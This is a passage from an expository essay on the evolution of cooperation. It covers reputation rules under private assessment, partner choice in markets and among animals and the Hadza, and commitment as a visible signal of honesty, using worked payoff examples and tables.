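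As mistakes accumulate, observers who use stern judging eventually can't tell cooperators from defectors. If half the observers think a recipient is good and half think the recipient is bad, the first half will approve of a donor who helps, and the other half will approve of one who refuses. Either way, half the population approves of the donor, and the same thing happens when the donor is next a recipient. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that under stern judging everyone's reputation, including a defector's, drifts to this even split no matter how rare the mistakes are.

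Hilbe and colleagues simulated each of the leading eight rules in populations where a third of the players followed the rule, a third helped everybody and a third helped nobody. Players saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those they saw. The table shows how often followers of five of the rules considered each kind of player good.

| Rule | Other followers | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors |
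|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88% | 97% | 8% |
| Consistent standing | 57% | 63% | 10% |
| Simple standing | 90% | 96% | 31% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Consistent standing and judging are third-order rules. Both agree with stern judging that a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad.)

Under all three standing rules, unconditional cooperators have better reputations than agents who follow the rules. A follower sometimes refuses to help a person whom only that follower considers bad, and everybody else sees the refusal as unjustified. When observers disagree, treating everybody well gives an agent some protection because it never makes such a refusal.

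In Hilbe and colleagues' simulation, followers of the Judging norm end up condemning everybody. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that Judging splits society into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight norms.

### Which rules survive disagreement?

Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 players imitate whoever was earning more, in a game where help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Simple standing and stern judging each prevailed less than 1% of the time. Standing prevailed 30% of the time, in a cycle where unconditional cooperators replaced its followers, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the followers eventually came back. Consistent standing prevailed 89% of the time, but its followers misjudged each other so often that cooperation usually stayed below 70%.

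Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analyzed the 16 second-order rules mathematically and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment. If observers make mistakes 1% of the time, about 98% of interactions are cooperative. Stern judging is never stable. Shunning can be, but with the same error rate its followers help only about 1% of the time.

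Even simple standing is stable only if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, falls within certain limits. With a 10% error rate, it was stable at a ratio of 3 but not at 20. Image scoring can invade if the ratio is too low, and unconditional cooperators can invade if it is too high. Unconditional cooperators have a slightly better reputation than players who follow simple standing, so they receive a little more help. When b/c is high enough, the benefit of this extra help exceeds the cost of helping people whom those players would refuse. This advantage lasts at least until the discriminating players have gone and defectors arrive.

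The two studies differ over simple standing mainly because they tested different things. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether an established rule can resist a small number of newcomers in a very large population. In Hilbe and colleagues' population of 50, a newcomer could also take over by luck, and a rule then had to win the population back from defectors. Simple standing may protect a cooperative society well, but it is bad at winning over a population of defectors, because they earn good reputations by refusing one another.

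Nobody knows which error rate is realistic. Boyd and Mathew (2021) note that researchers have never measured how often people misperceive cooperation, but expect mistakes to be frequent because people often have to guess what their partners expected of them.

### Getting observers to agree

Most proposed remedies either help observers agree or make a single mistake matter less. Gossip can do the first. If Carl had asked Ann about Ben before refusing him, the quarrel would have ended there. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) mentions some numerical evidence from Hilbe's team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. But gossip helps only if it is mostly honest. A public institution, such as a court or a credit bureau, goes further and issues one verdict for everybody to adopt. This restores public assessment, so stern judging works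 again, but a wrong verdict then becomes everybody's opinion.

*Empathy*, in this literature, means judging a donor by what the donor believed about the recipient. An empathetic Ann would see that Carl thought Ben was bad, and would excuse Carl's refusal. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list empathy among the mechanisms that earlier studies found helpful. It suits scrupulous agents, who may act on honest but mistaken beliefs, but it also gives an excuse to anyone who can pretend to have held one.

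Forgiveness can backfire as a remedy for disagreement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers observers who sometimes give a good reputation to a donor whom their rule condemns. This reduced cooperation under all of the leading eight rules, because observers forgave at different moments and so disagreed even more. Occasionally helping a recipient with a bad reputation did less damage, because everyone could see the help, but it brought little improvement.

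Observers do better when they forgive consistently. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels good and bad with a score on a longer scale, so that one misread act seldom turned a good player into a bad one. Four of the leading eight then supported high cooperation despite considerable noise. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024), observers pooled several observations of a person before judging. Their private opinions could then agree well enough to sustain cooperation without gossip or institutions, as long as they tolerated some bad acts.

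This tolerance protects honest agents from observers' mistakes, but it also gives opportunists room to cheat. If observers misread one act in 20 and condemn a player only when two acts both seem bad, they condemn someone who always helps once in 400 times, instead of the once in 20 they would if they judged a single act. But someone who cheats half the time also passes three times out of four, even if observers make no mistakes.

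### Judging people in groups

When several people contribute to a joint project, a donor cannot help the good members and refuse the bad ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, using a public goods game in which three players can each contribute 1 to a fund that is then multiplied by R. Reputations are public, and observers take into account how many of a player's two partners are good.

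Wei and colleagues found 128 assessment rules that sustain high cooperation even when R is as low as 1.1. All of them follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute when both partners are good, and good players should withhold when exactly one partner is bad. Withholding only when both are bad would be too late, because free-riders would already have spread. If 90% of players are good, 18% of players have exactly one bad partner and only 1% have two. Having two bad partners is so rare that the rules can treat that case either way.

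For a scrupulous agent, halting in a group is more awkward than refusing a single cheat, because a player who withholds still takes a share of the fund. Suppose R = 2 and a group has two good players and one bad one. If all three follow the principle, the good players pay nothing, and the bad player, whose partners are both good, pays 1 and recovers a good name. Each player then receives two thirds, so the good players profit from the bad one's payment. That may pass as restitution, but if the other good player contributes by mistake, the agent that halts is also free-riding on an innocent partner. To avoid this, it has to pay in, at a net cost of one third. It then keeps its good name under 64 of the 128 rules and becomes bad under the other 64.

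Reputations in groups can also collapse in a way they cannot in pairs. With public assessment and two-player interactions, a population settles at the same share of good players whatever share it starts with. In groups, under 12 of Wei and colleagues' 128 rules, it can settle at either of two levels separated by a tipping point, one with many good players and one with hardly any. This happens because bad players find it hard to recover. If a player can regain a good reputation only by contributing alongside two good partners, the chance of meeting such a pair is 81% when 90% of the population is good, but 1% when 10% is. Below the tipping point, players lose good reputations faster than they regain them.

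A temporary rise in errors can push a population into a state where an agent that never cheated is as likely as any other to be stuck with a bad reputation, and the population may stay there after errors return to their old level. This danger disappears if observers don't wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting unfounded accusations and giving people with bad reputations a fair second chance, if necessary through outside institutions that restore a reputation after a period of good conduct.

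## Being chosen as a partner

A customer who suspects a garage has overcharged her can take her car elsewhere next time. She doesn't have to work out whether earlier customers deserved their treatment, and nobody will think worse of her for leaving. The garage loses her business even though she wasn't trying to punish it. Partner choice avoids most of the difficulties observers have in judging refusals, provided another partner is available.

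### Partners in a market

In *Biological Markets* (1994), Noë and Hammerstein compared animals that choose mates or helpers to traders who compare offers. Arai (2022) explains in *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* that anyone in such a market must find the most valuable partner available and also be worth choosing, since rivals are after the same partners. The review *Biological trade and markets* adds that the threat of leaving gives an individual some control over its current partner, because desertion harms a partner much as a defection would.

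Partner choice rewards good partners only under certain conditions. Roberts and colleagues name three: potential partners differ in ability or intentions, others can learn about these differences from their helpful acts, and individuals are free to choose. Freedom to choose makes little difference if there are no alternatives, or if the effort of finding one outweighs the benefit of a better partner. Past conduct must also predict future conduct. Roberts and colleagues think it reasonable to expect this if conduct reflects a lasting ability or a lasting stake in the partner's welfare, or if individuals lose out by changing their behaviour.

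### Two garages

An honest business can earn more from each customer than a dishonest one, even if it earns less per job, because its customers return more often. Suppose an honest garage makes a profit of 3 on each job, while a rival makes 5 by charging for parts it never fitted. After each job, 80% of the honest garage's customers come back, but only 50% of the rival's do, because some of them discover the fraud. The honest garage can therefore expect five jobs from each customer and the rival two, which makes a customer worth 15 to the honest garage and 10 to the rival.

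This doesn't yet make honesty more profitable. If the rival can replace every lost customer immediately, it earns 5 a week against the honest garage's 3. If each garage waits T weeks between customers, the honest garage earns 15/(5 + T) a week and the rival earns 10/(2 + T).

| Weeks to find a new customer | Honest garage, per week | Rival, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
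| 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

If both garages take equally long to find a new customer, the honest one does better only when that wait is more than four weeks. Word of mouth helps by making the honest garage's wait shorter than its rival's. If the honest garage finds a new customer in one week, it does better whenever the rival needs more than two.

So customers must be able to leave easily, but a cheat must not be able to replace them easily. These requirements conflict, because a market where everyone quickly finds new partners also suits those who cheat and move on. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players are less able to discipline each other once they can end a partnership and find somebody else.

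The honest garage's extra income is a reward for conduct, so an opportunist could earn it too.

### Choosing whom to help

Under image scoring, a donor who meets a defector must either help it or damage its own record. Roberts removed this dilemma in his 2015 simulation by letting donors look for a better partner. He divided 10,000 players into groups of 100 and made help worth only twice its cost, a much harsher test than Nowak and Sigmund's ratio of ten to one. A player's score depended only on whether it had helped the last time it was a donor. A choosy donor drew group members at random until it found one whose last act as a donor was to help. If it sampled roughly the whole group without finding one, it had to deal with the last member drawn.

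Cooperation averaged 52% with random pairing and 96% when donors could choose whom to help. It reached the same 96% when every agent started as a defector. On a scale from −1 to 1, choice raised the average score of those who received help from −0.13 to 0.92, so help went almost entirely to helpers. Choice also made it unnecessary to know why somebody had refused to help. Standing, the rule that excuses a refusal to help a defector, raised cooperation to 85% under random pairing, but it did no better than plain image scoring once donors could choose.

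Roberts also links the result to the condition q > c/b. A donor who can choose can pick a recipient whose record it knows well, so it isn't limited to the average chance of knowing a recipient's record. This makes cooperation easier to sustain, though honest strangers presumably wait longer for their first chance.

When choosiness itself could evolve, about half of the players were choosy and cooperation averaged 88%. Roberts then penalized searching. Cooperation fell to 80% when each rejection halved a donor's chance of getting to play, and to 72% when each rejection cut that chance to a tenth. The penalty was mild in one respect, since a donor who missed its turn ended the round with a payoff no lower than that of one who had made a gift. Small groups were a greater problem. Choice worked almost as well in groups of ten as in groups of 100, but in groups of four cooperation dropped to 71%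 and defectors invaded periodically, as they do without choice.

### Does choosiness last?

If choosers drive out bad partners, the remaining partners are much alike, and an agent gains nothing by spending time comparing them. Choosiness then declines and bad partners can return, much as unconditional helpers allow defectors to spread under image scoring.

McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated this feedback in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*. Individuals inherited both a degree of cooperativeness and a standard for their partners. Each trait could drive the other upwards, since cooperative individuals do better when others are choosy, and choosy individuals do better when some of the available partners are very cooperative. How far the traits rose depended critically on how varied the population remained through mutation and similar processes, because the presence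 of bad partners gives individuals a reason to keep looking for good ones. Lifespan also mattered, because longer-lived individuals have more time to benefit from a good partner after the search.

### Fair shares and better offers

An agent's *outside option* is what it could get by leaving its current partner. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) used outside options to explain why people have a sense of fairness. According to *Free to choose*, they argue that individuals who can leave will reject exploitative partners but also need to attract good ones, so evolution favours people who neither make nor accept unfair offers.

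Suppose two equally productive partners make 12 together, and either could find somebody else who would split the 12 evenly. If changing partners costs nothing, neither will accept less than 6, so only an even split is possible. If it costs 1, leaving is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so neither will accept less than 5. If it costs 4, a partner will accept as little as 2. Somebody who faces a monopolist and could earn nothing elsewhere might accept almost any share. Equal division also depends on equal alternatives. A more productive partner who could get 8 elsewhere will demand at least 8, which is why the theory predicts shares in proportion to what people contribute.

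A good reputation improves an agent's outside options, because more partners are willing to work with it. An exposed cheat has few alternatives and must accept worse terms, even from a partner who has no interest in punishing it.

Competition can push offers beyond a fair share. In 1998 Roberts introduced the term *competitive altruism* for attempts to win partners by being more generous than others. The psychologist Barclay has developed the idea, and he, Roberts and their colleagues stress in their review that what counts is how much one helps compared with others. If two candidates want the same place in the partnership that makes 12, and each would make only 2 alone, one candidate's offer to give the chooser 6 can be beaten by an offer of 7. The bidding can continue until the winner keeps little more than 2, so most of the reward for being a good partner goes to the chooser.

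This is awkward for an agent that is honest but only ordinarily generous. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, observe that the most straightforward way to gain a cooperative reputation is to resist temptations to cheat, but that people can add to it by providing more than others do. A lavish opportunist could therefore outbid an honest rival. However, the value of a promise depends on how reliably the promiser keeps it. If a partner who keeps its word seven times in ten promises 7, and delivers nothing the other times, the offer is worth 4.9 on average. An agent known always to keep its word can win with an offer of 5, which leaves it 7 rather than the 5 it would keep if it had to match the promise of 7. The extra 2 would be a reward for its character, if the chooser could tell the two agents apart.

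### Do people compete to be chosen?

Experiments suggest that people give more when giving can get them chosen as a partner, at least when the prize is large enough. Barclay and Willer (2007) tested this in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two people each donated between $0 and $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In some sessions chance decided which one, and in others the third person chose. People gave more when the third person could choose than when that person could only see what they had given.

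In *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*, Sylwester and Roberts (2010) tested whether such generosity benefits the giver. Participants in groups of four contributed "lab pounds" to a common fund and could then select a partner for a second game. Those who had contributed more were more popular, and they gained more from better partnerships than they had given up. The Royal Society's *It pays to be altruistic* (2010) describes cooperation in the experiment as an investment in a reputation.

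*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found no such escalation. Its participants could spend money on intervening in other people's affairs, and they spent about as much when others could only observe them as when others could also choose them. One possible reason is that a chosen partner in the two earlier experiments received fresh money to play with, whereas a chosen partner in this one became the trustee in a trust game, where the trustor was free to send nothing. The trustee's position is closer to that of an honest business, which has no guarantee that customers will spend anything.

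The chance of being selected can also affect what people tell each other. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, people alternated between contributing to a common fund and gossiping about one another. They cooperated more when they had a chance of being selected, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors did. In Arai's experiments, people who had reason to think others were evaluating them as partners cooperated more but punished less, and punishing made a person less likely to attract partners. An agent that objects to cheating may therefore do better to leave a cheat quietly than to punish the cheat publicly.

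People who compete in generosity do not necessarily have good characters. In *Kill them with kindness*, Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 103 heterosexual women and found that those who reported more competitive altruism were also considerably more Machiavellian, or manipulative, and less agreeable. The sample is small and narrow, and the questionnaire asked specifically about kindness as a way of competing, which may partly explain the result. Still, the result is what we would expect if opportunists respond to the rewards for generosity.

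### Making and breaking links

The best-known experiment on leaving bad partners is by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Groups of about 20 people played online, and the computer began by linking a random 20% of all possible pairs as neighbours. In each round, a player could either pay 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100 points, or pay and give nothing. Players couldn't help some neighbours and refuse others, so leaving was the only way to single out a defector. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

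In one version of the experiment, the links between players never changed. In two others, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done, and could then cut the link between them or create one if there was none. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and 10% versions, but stayed high and stable in the 30% version. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

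Selecting 10% of pairs each round was too little because only one member of a selected pair could act, so a defector's neighbour had a 5% chance per round of being able to leave. Over the four further rounds a player could expect, that adds up to a 19% chance, compared with 48% in the 30% version. A defector in the slower network could thus expect to keep most of its victims until the game ended.

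Cooperation can also suffer when partners change too quickly. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* varied the rate at which links changed in a similar 15-round game and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates. When links changed very fast, defectors formed links with new partners faster than cooperators could cut ties with them.

### Cleaner fish and captive customers

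The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish, its clients. It prefers the client's living tissue, so it can cheat by taking a bite. Arai reports that cleaners take less tissue when other potential clients are nearby. They also serve clients of little value to them, apparently because more desirable clients prefer a cleaner that others have chosen. They do this more where there are many clients and many rival cleaners. Cleaners don't seem able to think about what others think of them, but all they need is a tendency to behave better in front of an audience.

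An animal can also use a good reputation to deceive. In *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish* (2002), Bshary described cleaners that treated small clients well and then bit the larger clients this attracted.

A bitten client's response depends on how many cleaners it can reach. Bshary and Grutter (2002) compared clients in *Asymmetric cheating opportunities and partner control in a cleaner fish mutualism*. Clients whose large ranges included several cleaners tended to swim off and visit a different one next time, while those whose small territories included only one chased it. Clients with only one cleaner can therefore punish it, but this takes effort that other clients can avoid by leaving. Where they can't punish it either, partner choice gives the cleaner no reason to be honest.

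### Able or willing?

A customer may prefer a brilliant mechanic who pads the bill to an honest one who can't find the fault. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, model the choice between an "able" partner, who has more to offer, and a "willing" one, who is more inclined to share it. If a partner's help is worth b per round, helping back costs c, and the partnership is likely to last n rounds, somebody who intends to cooperate should choose the willing partner when

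n(willing) × [b(willing) − c] > n(able) × [b(able) − c].

If c = 1 and help is worth 3 from the willing partner and 5 from the able one, a cooperator nets 2 per round with the willing partner and 4 with the able one. The willing partner is the better choice only if that partnership will last more than twice as long. Somebody who intends to cheat should always choose the able partner, because either partner would help a cheater only once and the able partner's help is worth more. Choosing the willing partner can therefore be evidence that the chooser intends to cooperate.

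Dhaliwal and colleagues tested these preferences by offering people a choice between two donors. One had $250 and had given $50 to somebody else. The other had $50 and had given $25, a larger share. In a hypothetical version with 87 participants, 66% wanted the richer donor for themselves. When 99 online workers played for real money, with cents in place of dollars, 69% did. The participants then chose between two other people, one who had picked the rich donor and one who had picked the generous donor. The person who had picked the generous donor was preferred by 68% of participants in the hypothetical version and 72% of the online workers. In the hypothetical version, even participants who had picked the rich donor for themselves preferred that person by two to one.

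People thus seem to want partners who care more about character than they do. But part of the reversal has a simpler explanation, at least in the hypothetical version. In the second choice, both people would have $100 to share, so only their willingness could matter, whereas in the first choice the rich donor was likely to give twice as much. On this reading, most people consider character but will trade it for enough money. An honest agent will probably be chosen when it is about as capable as its rivals, and passed over when it is much less capable.

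Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people usually chose the richer of two equally fair partners, but preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. The preference for fairness was especially strong when wealth was likely to change. This makes sense, because a partner's present wealth is then a poor guide to how much they can share later.

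### Evidence from hunter-gatherers

Many theorists suppose that partner choice shaped human morality in small foraging societies, so its effects should be visible in such societies today. The evidence is mixed. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite research on foragers, including the Martu of Australia, which found that generous hunters were popular hunting partners, often more popular than the most skilful hunters. Research among the Hadza of Tanzania gives the idea much less support.

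The Hadza change camp often, so they have many chances to choose whom they live with. Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, compared their contributions in a public goods game over several years. In any one year, people in the same camp contributed similar amounts, as they would under partner choice. But generous contributors were no more likely to live with other generous contributors later, and a person's contributions in one year did not predict their contributions in another. In a journal article on the same work, *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, Smith and colleagues report that the best predictor of a person's contribution was how much their current campmates gave. People apparently adapted to their camp instead of seeking out similar people.

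Smith also asked the Hadza to rank their campmates. They largely agreed that generosity and hard work make a good character, but not on which campmates had a good character. They slightly preferred to live with people of good character, and more strongly preferred to live with good hunters. Popular campmates had no more children than others, although they should have if being chosen brought an evolutionary advantage.

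So the Hadza had alternatives and could move to them, but two other conditions for partner choice seem to have failed. If generosity varies from year to year, last year's generosity is a poor reason to choose somebody, and if people disagree about who is generous, a good character earns little credit. However, a game played once a year is a crude measure of character and could easily miss differences that campmates notice in daily life. Unlike Smith's Hadza, a scrupulous agent would be consistent by definition, but in a society where people have learned that good behaviour seldom lasts, it might wait a long time for anybody to choose it as a partner.

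Later data give partner choice more support. Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Partner choice in human evolution*, collected rankings from 156 Hadza in 17 camps in 2016 and 2019. In 2016 people preferred both generous campmates and good foragers, with some evidence that foraging mattered more. By 2019 generosity mattered more. The preference for generosity also seemed stronger among people who had been to school, held a job or lived in a village. In *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more* (2022), 92 Hadza shared resources with campmates they had ranked, and those with more exposure to other cultures gave more to the people they thought generous. A preference that can change this much in three years is unlikely to be a fixed part of human nature, and how much people reward good character may depend a good deal on local custom.

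### Conduct that partners cannot see

Easy partner choice can reduce good behaviour in private. An individual has a stake in the welfare of a partner who would be hard to replace, and so has a reason to help even when nobody will know. That reason is weaker when a replacement is easy to find. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* models both effects and finds that partner choice usually increases the help that others can see but decreases anonymous help. The likely result is superficial cooperation, in which individuals help in public but replace a partner who gets into serious trouble and needs a lot of help.

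A scrupulous agent would not cheat a partner or break a promise to help, even if it could easily find another partner. This makes it more valuable in a market where partners are easy to replace, because fewer of its rivals there have any reason to behave well when unobserved. But a partner who can see only public conduct cannot reward the agent for behaving well in private.

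## Scruples as a commitment that others can detect

An opportunist can build a good public record, but some partners want to know what an agent does when nobody is watching. Prospect retells an example from the economist Robert Frank, in which two friends think about starting a restaurant, one as cook and the other as bookkeeper. The cook could easily cheat by exaggerating the cost of the food, and the bookkeeper by falsifying the accounts. If neither could detect the other's cheating, each should go ahead only if the other wouldn't cheat even when unobserved.

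An opportunist can't solve this problem by resolving to behave well, because it will again have an incentive to cheat as soon as the restaurant opens, and a sensible friend will foresee that. It therefore loses its share of an honest business, which may be worth more than anything it could have stolen, unless it can pass for somebody with scruples.

### Why a conscience might pay

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that being known as someone who blushes when lying can be a great advantage in situations that require trust, even though a blush can expose and embarrass the liar. He studied problems that people can solve only by committing themselves to do something that will look unattractive when the time comes, and he modelled people's tastes as developing because they help with such problems. Someone who would feel wretched about robbing a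 friend doesn't need to work out the chance of being caught, and the friend doesn't need to check the accounts. But a conscience attracts partners only if they can detect it, and a blush helps them do so.

A bad temper can work in the same way. In another of Frank's examples, a farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of his wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so a calculating farmer's threat to sue is empty. If the neighbour knows that the farmer would sue anyway out of anger, the neighbour keeps the cattle out and the farmer never has to pay a lawyer.

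Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. His book *Passions within Reason* (1988) includes a model in which finding out a person's character takes effort. Two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat who finds an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to identify another honest person, which guarantees earning 3. Honest people who don't check earn, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population. If that share is above three quarters, checking isn't worthwhile, so cheats find victims and multiply. If it is lower, honest people check and earn 3, while cheats can deal only with each other and earn 2. The population therefore settles at three quarters honest.

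### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument about rationality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His *straightforward maximizer* does whatever serves its interests best at each moment. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even if cheating them would benefit it more. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximizer, because constrained maximizers get opportunities that straightforward maximizers miss.

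The argument depends on how well agents can read each other's dispositions. If dispositions were perfectly visible, only constrained maximizers would find anyone to cooperate with. If they were invisible, a straightforward maximizer could have the same opportunities and also cheat. Gauthier supposed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

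His reasoning can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose that a share r of agents are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability m. One of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind, and suffers for it, with probability e. In all other meetings both sides defect. The average payoffs are then

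- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rm − (1 − r)e
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4re.

The constrained maximizer does better if

m/e > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

The rarer constrained maximizers are, the better they must be at telling each other from impostors. Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they fall for an impostor. That ratio must exceed 2.5 when they make up half the population, 6.5 when they make up a tenth, and 51.5 when they make up a hundredth.

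Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally, so an agent could benefit from having an honest disposition even when the honest act itself was irrational. This dispute makes little difference to whether scruples attract partners, since a prospective partner needs only to predict what the agent will do.

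A constrained maximizer differs slightly from a scrupulous agent because it feels no obligation to those who would cheat it. Both would refuse to cooperate with a likely defector in a prisoner's dilemma, where refusing breaks no promise. But if a notorious swindler delivers an extra crate by mistake, a scrupulous agent sends it back, while a constrained maximizer can keep it.

### A mechanism of its own

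In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) complain that biologists have largely overlooked this idea. Most models explain cooperation by repeated dealings or by population structure, in which relatives or neighbours deal mainly with one another, and fewer rely on partner choice. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment is a separate mechanism. An unselfish act lowers an individual's fitness, but being committed to the act can raise that individual's fitness by changing how others behave.

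This can happen in a single meeting between strangers. It can work through partner choice, since a trustor with two possible trustees should pick the one who is committed to returning the money. But a choice of partners isn't essential, because a trustor with only one possible trustee still has to decide whether to hand over any money.

In this account, unlike under image scoring, the trustor uses a record of past conduct as evidence of what the trustee will do next. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that reputation only supplies the information that commitment needs to work, whereas some theorists attribute the advantage of commitment to reputation itself. As with partner choice, nobody has to make a sacrifice to reward good conduct.

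People return money in trust games with strangers, and one common explanation is habit. If most of our dealings are with people we will meet again, we may treat every dealing that way. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this, partly because experiments show that people can tell quite accurately which games are likely to continue. An individual could also avoid the losses this habit causes by defecting at first and cooperating only once the game turned out to be repeated. They add that even people who meet every day may rarely have the chance to do each other a very good or very bad turn, so the prospect of another such chance may be too remote to keep anyone honest when the stakes are high.

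General kindness doesn't explain the results either. In an experiment by Cox (2004), trustees returned more when the trustor had chosen to send the money than when they had the same sum to divide but the other person had made no choice. The difference makes sense if the purpose of returning money is to encourage people to send it.

Promises seem to strengthen commitment. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) let one player invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100, and a second player then proposed how to divide the 100. The first player could reject the proposal. More first players invested when they could threaten to reject low offers, and more still invested when the second player could make promises. Second players kept those promises. Because most trust games allow no communication, Akdeniz and van Veelen think these games understate how far people can commit themselves.

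Commitment may also explain why people care so much about sincerity in their friends. In what Akdeniz and van Veelen call the insurance game, a lucky player gets 3 and an unlucky one gets nothing, but if the lucky one shares, both get 2. If each player is lucky half the time, two players who always share average 1.75 each, compared with 1.5 for two who never share. The lucky player loses by sharing, so a friend who helps only when it benefits them provides no insurance.

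An extortionist who can't be talked out of a threat may profit from a firm character, just as an honest trader does. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say €4, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A selfish proposer offers at most €1 to a responder who would accept anything, but €2 to one known to reject less. When Akdeniz and van Veelen assume that proposers can see a responder's minimum demand perfectly, evolution pushes these demands ever higher. They give the example of mafia bosses who destroy businesses that pay too little protection money.

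### How reliable does the signal have to be?

Akdeniz and van Veelen's example of the trust game is a little less generous than the one in the first section. A trustor either keeps €3 or gives it to a trustee, and it becomes €6. A committed trustee returns €4 and keeps €2, while an opportunist keeps all €6. A trustor who knows nothing about a trustee's character needs at least a three-quarters chance that the trustee is committed before risking €3 for a return of €4.

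An illustrative extension adds a signal, such as a blush or an honest face, that is right 80% of the time. Eight in ten committed trustees look committed, and so do two in ten opportunists. The best choice for trustors depends on how common committed trustees are.

| Committed trustees | Whom trustors trust | A committed trustee earns | An opportunist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 43% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
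| About 43% to 92% | Only those who look committed | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Above about 92% | Everybody | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The lower limit makes it hard for commitment to spread when few trustees are committed. Suppose 10 trustees in 100 are committed. Eight of them look committed, but so do 18 of the 90 opportunists, so only 31% of the trustees who look committed really are. Trustors therefore keep their money, and the honest trustees earn no more than the opportunists. If 43 trustees in 100 are committed, about 34 of them and 11 opportunists look committed, which is barely enough to give trustors the three-quarters chance they need.

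Between the limits, trustors believe committed trustees 80% of the time and mistake opportunists for committed trustees 20% of the time. Committed trustees earn 2 when believed, for an average of 1.6, while opportunists earn 6, for an average of 1.2. Committed trustees therefore become more common, because their character earns them trust that opportunists only sometimes get.

Once committed trustees exceed 92%, trustors become careless, because even a trustee who looks like an opportunist is probably honest, and the chance is high enough to justify handing over the money. Opportunists then earn 6 every time and multiply until trustors become wary again. The trustee population settles at about 92% committed and 8% opportunists, with trustors trusting about one in eleven of those who look like opportunists. At that point both kinds of trustee earn about 1.64.

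So in the long run scrupulous trustees do only as well as opportunists. That is enough to keep scruples from dying out, and everyone, including the opportunists, does better than in a population where nobody trusts anyone.

The first committed trustees could get past the barrier by starting in a small community where they happen to make up more than 43%, by developing a clearer signal, or by offering better terms. If they returned 5 instead of 4, trustors would need only a 60% chance of honesty, and the barrier would fall to about 27%. But each deal would then leave committed trustees only 1, or 0.8 on average, while opportunists making the same promise would still average 1.2, so the committed trustees would lose their advantage.

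The accuracy of the signal matters even more than the starting share. These figures apply to the range in which trustors rely on appearances.

| Accuracy of the signal | Share of committed trustees needed for trust to begin | A committed trustee earns | An opportunist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 70% | 56% | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 80% | 43% | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 25% | 1.80 | 0.60 |

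The break-even accuracy is 75%. An opportunist makes three times as much from each deal as a committed trustee, so the committed trustee has to win trust more than three times as often. A signal that is right 70% of the time lets trustors make some profitable deals, but opportunists gain more from it than committed trustees do. The required ratio depends on how much more a trustee can make by cheating. If a committed trustee kept 4 and an opportunist still took 6, the committed trustee would only have to win trust more than one and a half times as often.

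### Can people spot a cheat in advance?

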